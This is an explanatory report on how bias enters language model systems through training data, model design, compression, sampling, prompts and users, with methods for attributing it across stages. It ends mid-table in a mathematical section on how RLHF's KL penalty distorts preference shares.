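# Algorithmic, Deployment and User-Introduced Bias in Language Model Systems

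## What bias means and where it can enter

Bias in a language model system is a systematic difference in how its outputs treat groups of people or points of view. Skewed training data is the familiar cause, but choices made after training can matter as much. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had the open model LLaDA write stories about a manager. The model gave a female manager a probability of 66%, but under its default sampling rule (the procedure that turns probabilities into words), only 21% of the stories had one. Another sampling rule preserved the model's leaning toward female managers.

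### Measuring bias against a reference

Both results come from the same data and the same model. Whether 21% is biased depends on what it is compared with. The default rule's 21% share of women is 45 percentage points below the model's own probability of 66% and 29 points below an even split. The model's 66% is itself 16 points above an even split. An economist might prefer to compare with the share of women among working managers. Each of these comparisons uses a reference distribution, which is the baseline for measuring a skew. It can be the training data, the model's probabilities, population figures or parity, and nobody can check a claim of bias without knowing which one was used.

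The choice of reference is partly moral. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, note that women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, and ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that number. Google had recently changed its results to show more women. Better data would not settle what the search should show, because the 5% figure was accurate.

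Some definitions of bias include a moral judgment. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems*, which supplied much of the field's early vocabulary, calls a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. Statisticians use the word without implying blame. *Five views on the foundations of data science* criticizes how widely its meanings now range, from "benign statistical patterns to algorithmic racism". The definition that assumes least is a systematic difference measured against a stated reference, which leaves open whether the difference wrongs anyone.

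Outputs can also lean further than the reference, which is called bias amplification. If men are 70% of the mechanics in a training corpus and 90% of the mechanics in the stories a model writes, the model has amplified the corpus's skew by 20 points. The corpus was already 20 points above parity (50%).

Suresh and Guttag borrow a distinction between two kinds of harm from Solon Barocas and colleagues. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as a loan or a job interview, from members of a group. Representational harm occurs when it stigmatizes or stereotypes them. One case can involve both. For example, a search engine disproportionately showed adverts about criminal records to people who searched for African American names. The adverts spread a stereotype, and if they lead lenders to reject applicants, the harm is also allocative. A shortage of women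 managers in fiction is a representational harm, whereas a similar skew in software that ranks job applicants would deny people interviews.

### From training text to human decision

Suppose a firm gives its recruiters an AI assistant to rank applicants. The assistant's developer first pretrains a neural network, adjusting its numerical weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. In instruction tuning, the developer then trains the model on example requests with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Next, the model learns from human preferences. People compare alternative answers, a second model (the reward model) typically learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that score well.

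Each of these steps involves different people and technical components. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) maps the influences on a model by layer, placing crawlers, filters, tokenizers and training objectives at the corpus layer, and annotators, raters and safety teams at the fine-tuning layer. A bias in the finished assistant could come from any of them, so *How far can bias go?* (2024) traces associations between gender and occupation in the open model OLMo from the pretraining data through to the tuned model.

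After training, later steps can still change what the recruiter sees. An engineer may compress the model to make it cheaper to run, by storing each weight at lower numerical precision (quantization) or deleting weights that seem to matter little (pruning). When the model runs, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. Temperature, a common setting, sharpens or flattens the probabilities, while top-k and top-p sampling discard unlikely tokens before one is picked.

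The builder of the application then writes a system prompt, instructions that come before the conversation and that the user usually never sees. Retrieval software searches a collection, perhaps the firm's old personnel files, and inserts what it finds into the model's input. A memory feature saves notes from earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones, so a passing remark can persist after the conversation ends. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) tests for this with simulated users who let slip a stereotype while asking a legitimate academic question, for instance by complaining about a group or showing it patronizing concern.

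Users bring their wording, their assumptions and clues about who they are. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk and Alarcón, 2026) sorts these clues into names and surface markers, writing style and dialect, and stated identity, and focuses on identical requests that get different answers depending on who asks. A person then makes the final decision. The recruiter may accept the whole ranking, or follow it only where it agrees with a hunch.

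A configured system is a model together with its instructions, settings, data sources, answer format and surrounding software. Two firms can run the same model in quite different configured systems, so a bias score for the model may not describe either system well.

### How the main classifications divide the ground

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and how designers deal with them. Emergent bias appears only in use, for example when a system's users differ from those its designers had in mind. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) instead sorts biases by stage of development and identifies seven sources. Suresh and Guttag report that another 2021 paper, a survey by Mehrabi and colleagues, groups biases by whether they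 involve the data, the algorithm or the user.

That last grouping is the closest to what a language model system needs, with one more cut to separate training from everything after it:

- Data bias is a skew in outputs that comes from what the training data contains, omits or mislabels.
- Algorithmic bias, in the narrow sense, is a skew that model design or the training procedure adds while the data stays fixed. Many authors use the phrase far more widely; the definition in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, covers any output that favors some groups without a justified reason.
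- Implementation bias is a skew that enters when someone compresses a finished model, samples from it, instructs it or connects it to other software.
- User-introduced bias comes from what a user writes, assumes, reveals or does with the output.

Deployment-stage bias is the umbrella term for implementation bias and user-introduced bias. The seven sources fit these terms unevenly.

| Suresh and Guttag's source | How it arises, with their example | Nearest term |
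|---|---|---|
| Historical | Accurate data reflects a world that leads to harmful outputs: word representations tie "nurse" to women | Data bias |
| Representation | The sample has too little of some group: about 45% of the images in ImageNet came from the United States, 1% from China | Data bias |
| Measurement | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real quantity: arrests stand in for crime | Data bias |
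| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things: general tools take local rap lyrics in Chicago teenagers' tweets for aggression | Algorithmic bias |
| Learning | Modeling choices widen gaps in performance: training for privacy or compactness costs rare groups most | Algorithmic bias, or implementation bias if compression follows training |
| Evaluation | The benchmark does not resemble the users: dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks | None; the skew goes unnoticed |
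| Deployment | People use the system for something other than its purpose: courts use reoffending scores to help set the length of sentences | User-introduced bias |

The two older schemes can classify the same case differently. Suresh and Guttag imagine a developer who trains a hiring tool on résumés and human assessors' ratings of them, then finds that it marks women down. Friedman and Nissenbaum would call this preexisting bias because the assessors' prejudice existed before the software. Suresh and Guttag call it measurement bias because the rating is a faulty proxy for the qualification the developer wanted to predict. They explicitly count annotators' prejudices as measurement bias and reserve historical bias for stereotypes in wider society that enter a dataset.

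The disagreement matters in practice. Suresh and Guttag describe dataset creation as a series of functions, including *s*, which samples the population, and *t*, which turns the true quantity *Y* into the recorded label *Y′*. Collecting more women's résumés changes *s* but not *t*, so the new examples will have ratings skewed in the same way. A developer can tell this from knowing that the prejudice entered through *t*, but not from knowing that it is old.

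Suresh and Guttag's seven-part scheme has no clear category for the effect in the LLaDA stories, which Friedman and Nissenbaum would presumably have called technical bias. In the scheme, learning bias concerns how developers optimize a model, and deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and its actual use. A sampling rule fits neither definition, so this report classes it as implementation bias. It does the same with a prejudiced document that retrieval software pulls in, because the document is data the model never trained on.

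### Hooker's argument that data is not the whole cause

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Sara Hooker (2021) rejects the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. She first considers what fixing the bias would require if that belief were true. Developers would resample or reweight the training examples, but they would need to know in advance which sensitive attributes cause the trouble. They would also need complete labels for those attributes and for every proxy, meaning any feature from which a model could infer the attribute.

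Hooker argues that real projects seldom meet either condition. Collections of images and text are too large and varied for anyone to label every feature. Datasets categorize race and gender inconsistently, and people often find questions about these attributes intrusive, so the labels are noisy or incomplete. Some skew will therefore remain in the data, and the harm depends on what the model does with it.

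Training optimizes an objective, normally some measure of predictive accuracy. Standard objectives contain no term for fairness, robustness, privacy or compactness, but a developer's design choices affect all of these anyway. Hooker compares designing a model to building a house from a fixed supply of bricks, where a larger living room means smaller rooms elsewhere. Improving one property of a model can likewise worsen another. Most real datasets have a few common patterns and a long tail of rare ones, and the resulting losses fall disproportionately on the tail, including any protected group in it.

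Several kinds of design choice can introduce bias. Differential privacy, a family of methods that limits how much any one training example can influence a model, reduced accuracy disproportionately for darker-skinned faces and for people who tweet in African American English. In experiments by Hooker and colleagues, quantization and pruning preserved performance on the most frequent features but reduced it on rarer ones linked to gender and age. Training length also matters, because networks learn rare and difficult patterns late and miss them if a developer stops early.

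Hooker concludes that total harm results from data and design together, and that changing the design is often more feasible than labeling everything. One proposal that needs no group labels is to compare a model's predictions before and after compression, and send the examples that compression affects most to human reviewers. Engineers who think of bias as a dataset problem can leave responsibility for it to whoever owns the dataset.

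The premises support a somewhat narrower conclusion than "design causes bias", because in nearly every case the affected group was already rare in the data and the design choice enlarged the gap. This is an interaction effect, the part of an outcome that appears only when two causes are present together. The experiments don't settle whether a training method can skew outputs when the data has no relevant imbalance, and they tested classifiers, mostly of images, rather than conversational models. But the argument does show that when data is skewed, it doesn't necessarily account for all of the skew in the outputs. *Bias in the Machine?* accepts the same two preconditions for repairing data but is more pessimistic about engineering in general, arguing that neither statistical parity nor mitigation techniques can deliver fairness on their own.

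### What "balanced data" can mean

Data can be balanced in one respect and unbalanced in another. So even if rarity in the data causes much of the harm, balancing the data may not show how much harm has other causes.

Equal counts are the simplest kind of balance, and sometimes they are enough. In another hypothetical case, Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She adds pictures of women until the data includes equal numbers of women and men, and the detector improves. Her colleague with the résumé ratings tries the same approach, but it doesn't help.

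Equal counts also leave associations untouched. Take a corpus with 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men, in which 800 of the women are nurses and 200 are engineers, while the men's figures are the reverse. Group sizes match exactly, and 80% of the nurses are women, so a model that learns the corpus faithfully will expect "she" after "nurse". To equalize the association, an editor has to make the share of nurses the same within each group:

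P(nurse | woman) = P(nurse | man)

A corpus can meet this condition without having equal numbers of women and men. For example, a corpus of 100 women and 1,900 men meets it if half of each group are nurses, but a model trained on that corpus will predict that a person is a man whether or not the person is a nurse.

Some people call a dataset balanced when it matches the population, but such a dataset can contain little data about small groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical model meant to serve adults aged 18 to 40, of whom pregnant people might be 5%. Even a perfectly representative sample would give the model less data about pregnant people than about the rest of the group.

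Difficulty is harder to equalize than any of these. Google PAIR, a Google research group, illustrates one reason with a model trained for privacy on handwritten digits, which can do well on the digit 1 overall and very badly on 1s that slant to the left. These 1s are hard because the training set has few of them, not because of the slant itself, and equal numbers of every digit would not fix that shortage. In medicine, the task itself can be the problem. The same illness may present differently in women and men, and a model that fits a single rule to both can fail one sex more often even with equal numbers of patients. The labels may also differ in quality. If doctors miss a condition more often in women, a dataset with as many women as men, and the same recorded rate of illness in each, still contains more wrong labels for the women. Experimenters who find bias "despite balanced data" have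 therefore ruled out only the imbalance they measured and removed.

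## Telling design effects from data effects

To measure how much one stage contributes to a bias, an experimenter changes that stage, holds the others fixed and compares the outputs. If the gap between two groups grows after an engineer compresses a model, while the prompts and the sampling rule stay the same, then compression caused the growth. This is hard to do in practice because few people can change the early stages of a language model, and outsiders often cannot hold the later ones fixed.

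### Who can hold what fixed

| What changes | What must stay fixed | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Architecture, objective, amount of text, training schedule, all later stages | A lab, or a research group working with small models |
| Architecture or objective | The training data and all later stages | The same |
| Instruction or preference training | The pretrained weights, and either the examples or the method | A lab, or a holder of open weights who also has the training examples and recipe |
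| Compression | The original weights, the prompts, the sampling rule | A lab or a holder of open weights |
| Sampling rule | The weights and prompts | The same; an application builder can change only the settings the provider offers |
| System prompt, retrieved documents, memory, answer format | The model version, its settings, the user's request | An application builder |
| The user's wording or apparent identity | Everything above | Anyone, though an outsider with only a chat window cannot confirm that the rest stayed fixed |

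Experiments on pretraining data are the most expensive. For example, *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) trained three architectures on each of three datasets, nine models in all, and cut the two larger datasets to 89 billion tokens to match the third. This design makes it possible to vary either the data or the architecture while holding the other fixed. The control is still imperfect, because the three architectures differ slightly in parameter count.

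Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, decided that pretraining one model on several corpora would be too costly. Instead, they swapped instruction datasets between two finished models, a method they call cross-tuning. This required open weights, public instruction data and the original recipes.

Paid API access gives an outsider more control over a model than a chat window does, but not full control. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) set out to test five models on hiring, lending and medical triage with reasoning switched off, but one provider's service rejected that setting. They ran that model at the lowest reasoning level available throughout. Comparisons within the model remained valid, but differences between it and the other four could partly reflect the reasoning setting.

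### Two causes at once

Suppose an experimenter can change both the training data and the sampling rule of a hiring assistant, and measures the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of men and women it recommends. The numbers below are invented.

| | Faithful sampler | Distorting sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 2 | 6 |
| Skewed data | 10 | 22 |

The gap rises by 20 points from the best configuration to the worst, and the same four measurements are consistent with two ways of dividing that rise between the data and the sampler. If the experimenter changes the data first, the gap goes from 2 to 10, so the data accounts for 8 points and the sampler for 12. If she changes the sampler first, the gap goes from 2 to 6, so the sampler accounts for 4 points and the data for 16.

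The answers differ because the two causes interact. Separately, the data adds 8 points and the sampler adds 4, so together they should produce a gap of 2 + 8 + 4 = 14. The actual gap is 22. The interaction effect is the difference:

22 − 10 − 6 + 2 = 8

Whichever change comes second gets the blame for all 8 of these points.

An experimenter can avoid choosing an order by averaging each cause's contribution over all of them. The result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a coalition's gains among its members. The data gets (8 + 16) / 2 = 12 points and the sampler gets (12 + 4) / 2 = 8. With two causes, this splits the interaction effect equally. With more causes, the method takes much more work because the experimenter has to measure every combination, and there are four combinations for two causes but 128 for seven.

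The Shapley value is a convention for dividing credit, and it does not predict what a repair would achieve. From a gap of 22, repairing only the data removes 16 points and repairing only the sampler removes 12. These add up to more than 20 because either repair eliminates the interaction. A firm deciding what to fix first needs the 16 and the 12, whereas someone apportioning responsibility might prefer the Shapley figures.

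The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. The skewed data alone multiplies the gap by 5 and the distorting sampler alone multiplies it by 3, so multiplying the two effects predicts a gap of 30 when both are present. The actual gap is 22, which means the two causes dampen each other when measured in ratios, even though they reinforce each other when measured in points. Anyone who claims an interaction therefore has to state which scale they used.

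Something similar may happen in real training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. One measure, CrowS-Pairs, uses paired sentences to test how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised this score by 3.70 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. If both changes are real, whether the filter increases bias depends on the corpus.

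### Safeguards against false attribution

The drop of 1.85 points and the rise of 3.70 may not both be real. A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten such runs of a small model, Pythia 410M, the CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. The difference between two such runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points (1.21 × √2). The filtered models were larger, but if they vary about as much, the drop could easily be chance and the rise is only suggestive. Training ten seeds per condition would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.5 points.

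Another safeguard is the paired test, which compares outputs for two inputs or settings that differ in only one respect. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) put the same questions to each model before and after quantization, so the mix of hard and easy questions was the same in both conditions. They then randomly swapped the "before" and "after" labels 1,000 times. If quantization had no effect, the labels would be interchangeable, and the real difference should look like the shuffled ones.

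Paired comparisons are unreliable if the pairs don't match. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions as a check, and one new wording seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by about a third of a standard deviation. The cause was a scheduling error that had attached those names to weaker applications. The effect disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications.

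Adding a prejudiced message to a conversation also changes two things at once, because it introduces both a prejudice and an extra message. A neutral message can serve as a control to separate their effects. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, found that a neutral message raised one Llama model's bias score more than a biased message did. Vohra and Ravikiran used a related control, a placebo, in which they divided candidates whose names all suggested the same race and gender into meaningless groups, so that any gap between the groups would be a false positive.

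These precautions mostly guard against seeing an effect that isn't there. A null result has the opposite problem, since a test may find nothing because it is too weak. One remedy is to plant a disparity of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
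| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. A disparity planted in the rankings tests only the analysis, so it can't show whether the names affected the models.

Equivalence bounds make a null result more informative because they let the experimenter test whether the data rule out any effect larger than a margin chosen beforehand. An ordinary significance test only checks whether the data rule out an effect of zero. In the usual equivalence test, the experimenter computes a 90% confidence interval and concludes that the effect is smaller than the margin only if the whole interval lies within that margin of zero.

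Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin for rankings at 0.067 positions, the largest ranking disparity in an earlier study of charitable aid. Their first 150 hiring lists were inconclusive because the interval reached 0.174 positions from zero. After they added 600 lists, the interval reached only 0.052 positions from zero, which rules out a hiring disparity as large as the published one. They did not extend the lending and triage rankings, where the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a disparity of 0.067 in either. They disclose that they decided to collect more hiring data after looking at the first result, which makes the bound somewhat weaker evidence than if they had fixed the sample size in advance.

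### When an average hides opposite changes

A stage can have large effects on individual groups even when its average effect is zero. If compression raises the rate of biased answers by 10 points for one group and lowers it by 10 points for another group of equal size, the overall rate stays the same.

Hua and colleagues found that, across all their models, quantization changed biased responses by −1.1% for short people and +1.6% for men. Among the quantized versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the figures were −10.3% and +7%. The extremes were −14.1% for short people in one version of that model and +18.6% for men in a version of a much smaller Qwen model. Individual answers also flipped between biased and unbiased where the total barely changed.

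The same thing happens with seeds. In the ten Pythia runs, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.94 points between the lowest and highest run, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. Results can also conflict between benchmarks. When one corpus was built without Reddit text, the resulting model's race score moved in opposite directions on CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet, another common stereotype test.

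An experimenter therefore needs the four cells of the invented example for each group separately. But more groups mean more comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. In the quantization experiments, 17.8% of changes in bias scores were statistically significant before Hua and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, and 11.4% were afterward.

### The objection that later stages only expose bias

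The discussion so far has treated the later stages as causes of bias in their own right. A skeptic can object that compression, sampling and instructions can only expose a bias that was already there, because they operate on weights whose associations came from the data. Itzhak and colleagues draw a similar distinction between latent bias, a pattern that a model acquires in pretraining, and observed bias, the form it takes in the outputs.

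Yahia and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for the objection. They examined more than 780 saved checkpoints from different points in training. In the open model OLMo 2 1B, most of the rise in stereotype scores came within the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was acquiring basic language ability. They also measured how strongly pairs of words go together in the pretraining text, using pointwise mutual information:

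PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The association value is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. In the untrained model, these values did not correlate positively with the model's preference for stereotyped sentences. A positive correlation emerged within about 2,000 training steps and largely remained after instruction and preference training.

Yahia and colleagues tested whether tuning had created new mechanisms for stereotyping. They scrambled a model's internal representation of the word naming a group, then restored parts of its internal activity to find which ones brought the stereotyped preference back. In the tuned model, restoring activity copied from the pretrained model worked about as well as restoring the tuned model's own activity. Tuning did change the strength of some preferences. Stereotyping by profession rose 14.1% in OLMo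 2 and fell 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

This is good evidence, but only about one kind of bias at one kind of stage. The tests compared the probabilities of prepared sentences in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and did not cover compression, sampling, system prompts or retrieval. An effect of pretraining is also not necessarily an effect of data. Itzhak and colleagues found that models sharing a pretrained base resembled each other more than models sharing instruction data, but their two main bases, OLMo and T5, differ in both architecture and corpus, so the result does not show which of the two mattered.

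The first of two replies to the objection is that exposing a bias still causes harm, and somebody chose to do it. In the invented example, the distorting sampler widens the gap from 10 to 22 points when the data is skewed. The extra 12 points may draw on associations in the data, but the women who lose recommendations would have kept them under the other sampler. The skeptic has explained where the stereotype came from, but not why these women were passed over. This reply establishes responsibility for the outcome, but it doesn't show that a later stage can create a skew.

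The second reply is that some skews match no social pattern in the data. The clearest case is the position effect, in which an item's place in a prompt or list helps or hurts it. Part of this effect comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers pass information between tokens through attention, and a causal mask limits each token's attention to itself and the tokens before it. Before training, each token attends roughly equally to all of these.

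If each token in a three-token text attends equally to itself and every earlier token, then after one layer the second token is half first token and half itself, and the last token is an equal mixture of all three. After two layers, the last token is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own content forward unchanged. If these supply half of every layer's output, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, and the middle token has the least influence.

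Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the general case. For a long text and a network of *H* layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position *x* (0 at the start, 1 at the end) is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, this measure of influence equals 1 at every position. With more layers, it grows without limit toward the start of the text, and residual connections add a spike at the final token. The resulting U shape closely matched measurements on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network. The ratio between the most and least influential positions was about 100 in that network and about 1,000 in a pretrained version. Chowdhury notes that influence does not directly measure how well a model retrieves information, and that training might overcome the pattern.

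Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found another skew that exists before a network is trained on any data. They gave random text to an untrained GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters, and it predicted the same token up to 10.2% of the time, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Which token it was depended on the random seed. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-style network. A skew toward an arbitrary token is also very different from a preference for a social group.

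Training data still matters to position effects. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. Even when the correct item was equally likely to be in any place, the networks favored early items, and deeper networks favored them more strongly. But accuracy followed a U shape only when the training data favored both the first and last places. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) puts more weight on the data. It attributes the U shape to a mixture of tasks that require distant and recent information, though it also finds that architecture contributes.

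Some recent models show little position bias in English. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 performs almost equally well wherever the information appears in the input. Qwen3-30B-MoE does so in English, but its performance varies with position in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. Its architecture is the same in every language, so the difference probably comes from the training data.

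A position effect creates bias between groups only when the groups tend to appear in different positions. This could happen in an application that lists candidates by surname or by past hiring decisions. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as the largest demographic effect.

### What would count for each side

If the skeptic is right that the sampler only exposes what the data contains, the gap for balanced data in the invented table should be 2 instead of 6, because the sampler would have nothing to expose. An equivalence test that ruled out any extra gap large enough to matter would support the skeptic. So would finding that, across many groups, the skew a later stage brings out is proportional to the association in the corpus.

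A skew is evidence of a design effect if it exists before training, appears with balanced data, or is just as large between placebo groups as between real ones. Position effects in untrained networks meet the first condition. Such evidence is harder to get for social stereotypes, because "balanced" data may still contain an unmeasured imbalance.

A sharper test would be to train two models on corpora that are identical except that one swaps the roles of men and women, then apply the same sampler or compression method to both. If that later step only brings out bias already in the data, the skew it adds should reverse between the two models. Any added skew that keeps the same direction in both must come from something other than the data.

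## Mathematical results on preference training

A later stage of training can skew a model's outputs even if the data used in that stage is accurate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of preference training, is the clearest case because its ideal result can be found with algebra. Suppose 70% of the people who compare two answers to a question of taste prefer answer A, and the developer records this split exactly. A perfectly trained model may then give answer A 70% of the time, 95% of the time or practically always, depending on one training setting and on how often the model gave each answer beforehand.

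### From comparisons to rewards

RLHF first turns comparisons into scores. It normally relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which assumes that every answer has a numerical reward *r* and that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted split in preferences between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. A 70/30 split corresponds to a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a 51/49 split to a difference of 0.04. The developer trains a reward model to assign the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this recovers the true rewards under ideal conditions, and then examines what can still go wrong.

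In the next step, the developer trains the language model to earn a high average reward. If the model gives answer A with probability π and answer B otherwise, its average reward is

π r(A) + (1 − π) r(B) = r(B) + π [r(A) − r(B)]

The average reward is a straight line in π. If A's reward is higher by any amount, the average is greatest at π = 1, so a 51/49 preference becomes 100/0. A 99/1 preference has the same result, because the size of the majority affects only the slope of the line.

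### The optimum with a penalty

In practice, developers subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model from which RLHF starts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that the penalty keeps the language natural and stops the model from collapsing onto a few answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

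KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and large when the trained model gives high probability to answers that are improbable under the reference. The developer maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best possible policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. The marginal value of probability is therefore the same for every answer *y*:

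r(y) − β ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

For two answers, the Bradley-Terry model makes e^r(y) proportional to the share of people *p(y)* who prefer that answer, so

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p(y)^(1/β)

Each answer's probability is proportional to its preference share raised to the power 1/β, times its reference probability. With a 70/30 preference, a 90/10 reference and β = 1, the two products are 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which normalize to about 95/5. The table shows how often the ideal model gives answer A, which 70% of people prefer, under three reference models.

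| Penalty strength β | Reference 50/50 | Reference 90/10 | Reference 10/90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 21% |
| 10 | 52% | 91% | 11% |
| Penalty overwhelms reward | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Among the settings in the table, only an even reference with a penalty strength of β = 1 reproduces the 70/30 split. If the reference is 90/10, answer A's share never falls below 90%, whatever the value of β. With a 10/90 reference, a β of about 0.28 would restore 70/30, but it would turn an even reference into 95/5. Developers normally choose one β for all prompts, so they cannot correct every question this way.

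The formula also separates the effect of earlier training from that of the preferences. The two effects add in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities), but they interact when measured in percentage points. At β = 1, the 90/10 reference contributes 2.20 and the 70/30 preference contributes 0.85, for a total of 3.05, or 95/5.

### How strong the distortion is in practice

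*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises preference shares to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, if the reference model gives two responses equal probability, an 80/20 preference between them becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. If a reward model learned a difference of 0.085 instead of 0.85 for a 70/30 split, a β of 0.1 would exactly undo the error. Xiao and colleagues accept that β may compensate for an imperfect reward model in this way, so a small β alone doesn't prove distortion.

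This defense doesn't apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative that trains the language model directly on comparisons. DPO has the same ideal optimum, but its training loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to the language model's own probabilities, so there is no separately learned reward whose scale β could correct.

### Preference collapse with and without the penalty

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case where a model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which carries the reference model's skew into the result. If the reference model assigns an answer zero probability, the product in the formula is zero no matter how many people prefer that answer. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence, the broad family it belongs to, does not remove the problem.

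Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, to find out whether such extreme references occur. The reference model usually gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that length is responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks roughly exponentially as the response gets longer. If they are right, many of these lopsided pairs reflect a difference in length rather than a near-total preference for one response.

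*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a later survey, cites Xiao and colleagues for a theorem that ties preference collapse to training *without* a KL penalty. This seems to contradict the diagnosis above, but the same formula covers both claims. As β approaches zero, the model converges on the answer most labelers prefer, as the survey's theorem states. The problem Xiao and colleagues describe arises when β is substantial, because the reference model's favorite then gets more probability than the labelers' preferences justify. Strengthening the penalty moves the model from the first distortion toward the second, and with a 90/10 reference it never passes through the labelers' 70/30 split.

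The survey gives inconsistent explanations for the related problem of mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing a few similar outputs. Its introduction attributes the problem to overly strong KL penalties, but a later table attributes it to weak regularization. A strong penalty should produce narrow outputs only if the reference model was already narrow, whereas a weak penalty can produce them from any reference model that gives the majority's answer some probability.

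### The entropy remedy

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the model's probabilities equal the preference shares. They replaced the KL term with an unknown function R(π) and required the optimum to satisfy π(y) ∝ e^r(y). This leads to a differential equation,

π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

whose solution is R(π) = −ln π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −ln π is the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of how widely they are spread. The developer therefore maximizes reward plus entropy, and the reference model drops out. For a 70/30 preference, the result is 70/30 whatever the model's earlier leanings. Xiao and colleagues call this preference-matching regularization.

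Applying the remedy directly damaged the generated text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns its own text higher probability, was about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. One response from Llama-2-7B consisted of the word "thank" repeated. The number of possible token sequences is enormous and nearly all are meaningless, so rewarding a model for spreading probability across them encourages nonsense unless the reward model reliably gives it low scores.

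The practical version applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold. This reintroduces the reference model, which determines which responses pass the threshold but no longer affects their relative shares.

Xiao and colleagues tested this version by measuring the divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero means a perfect match. The table shows the best result from the three thresholds they tried.

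| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
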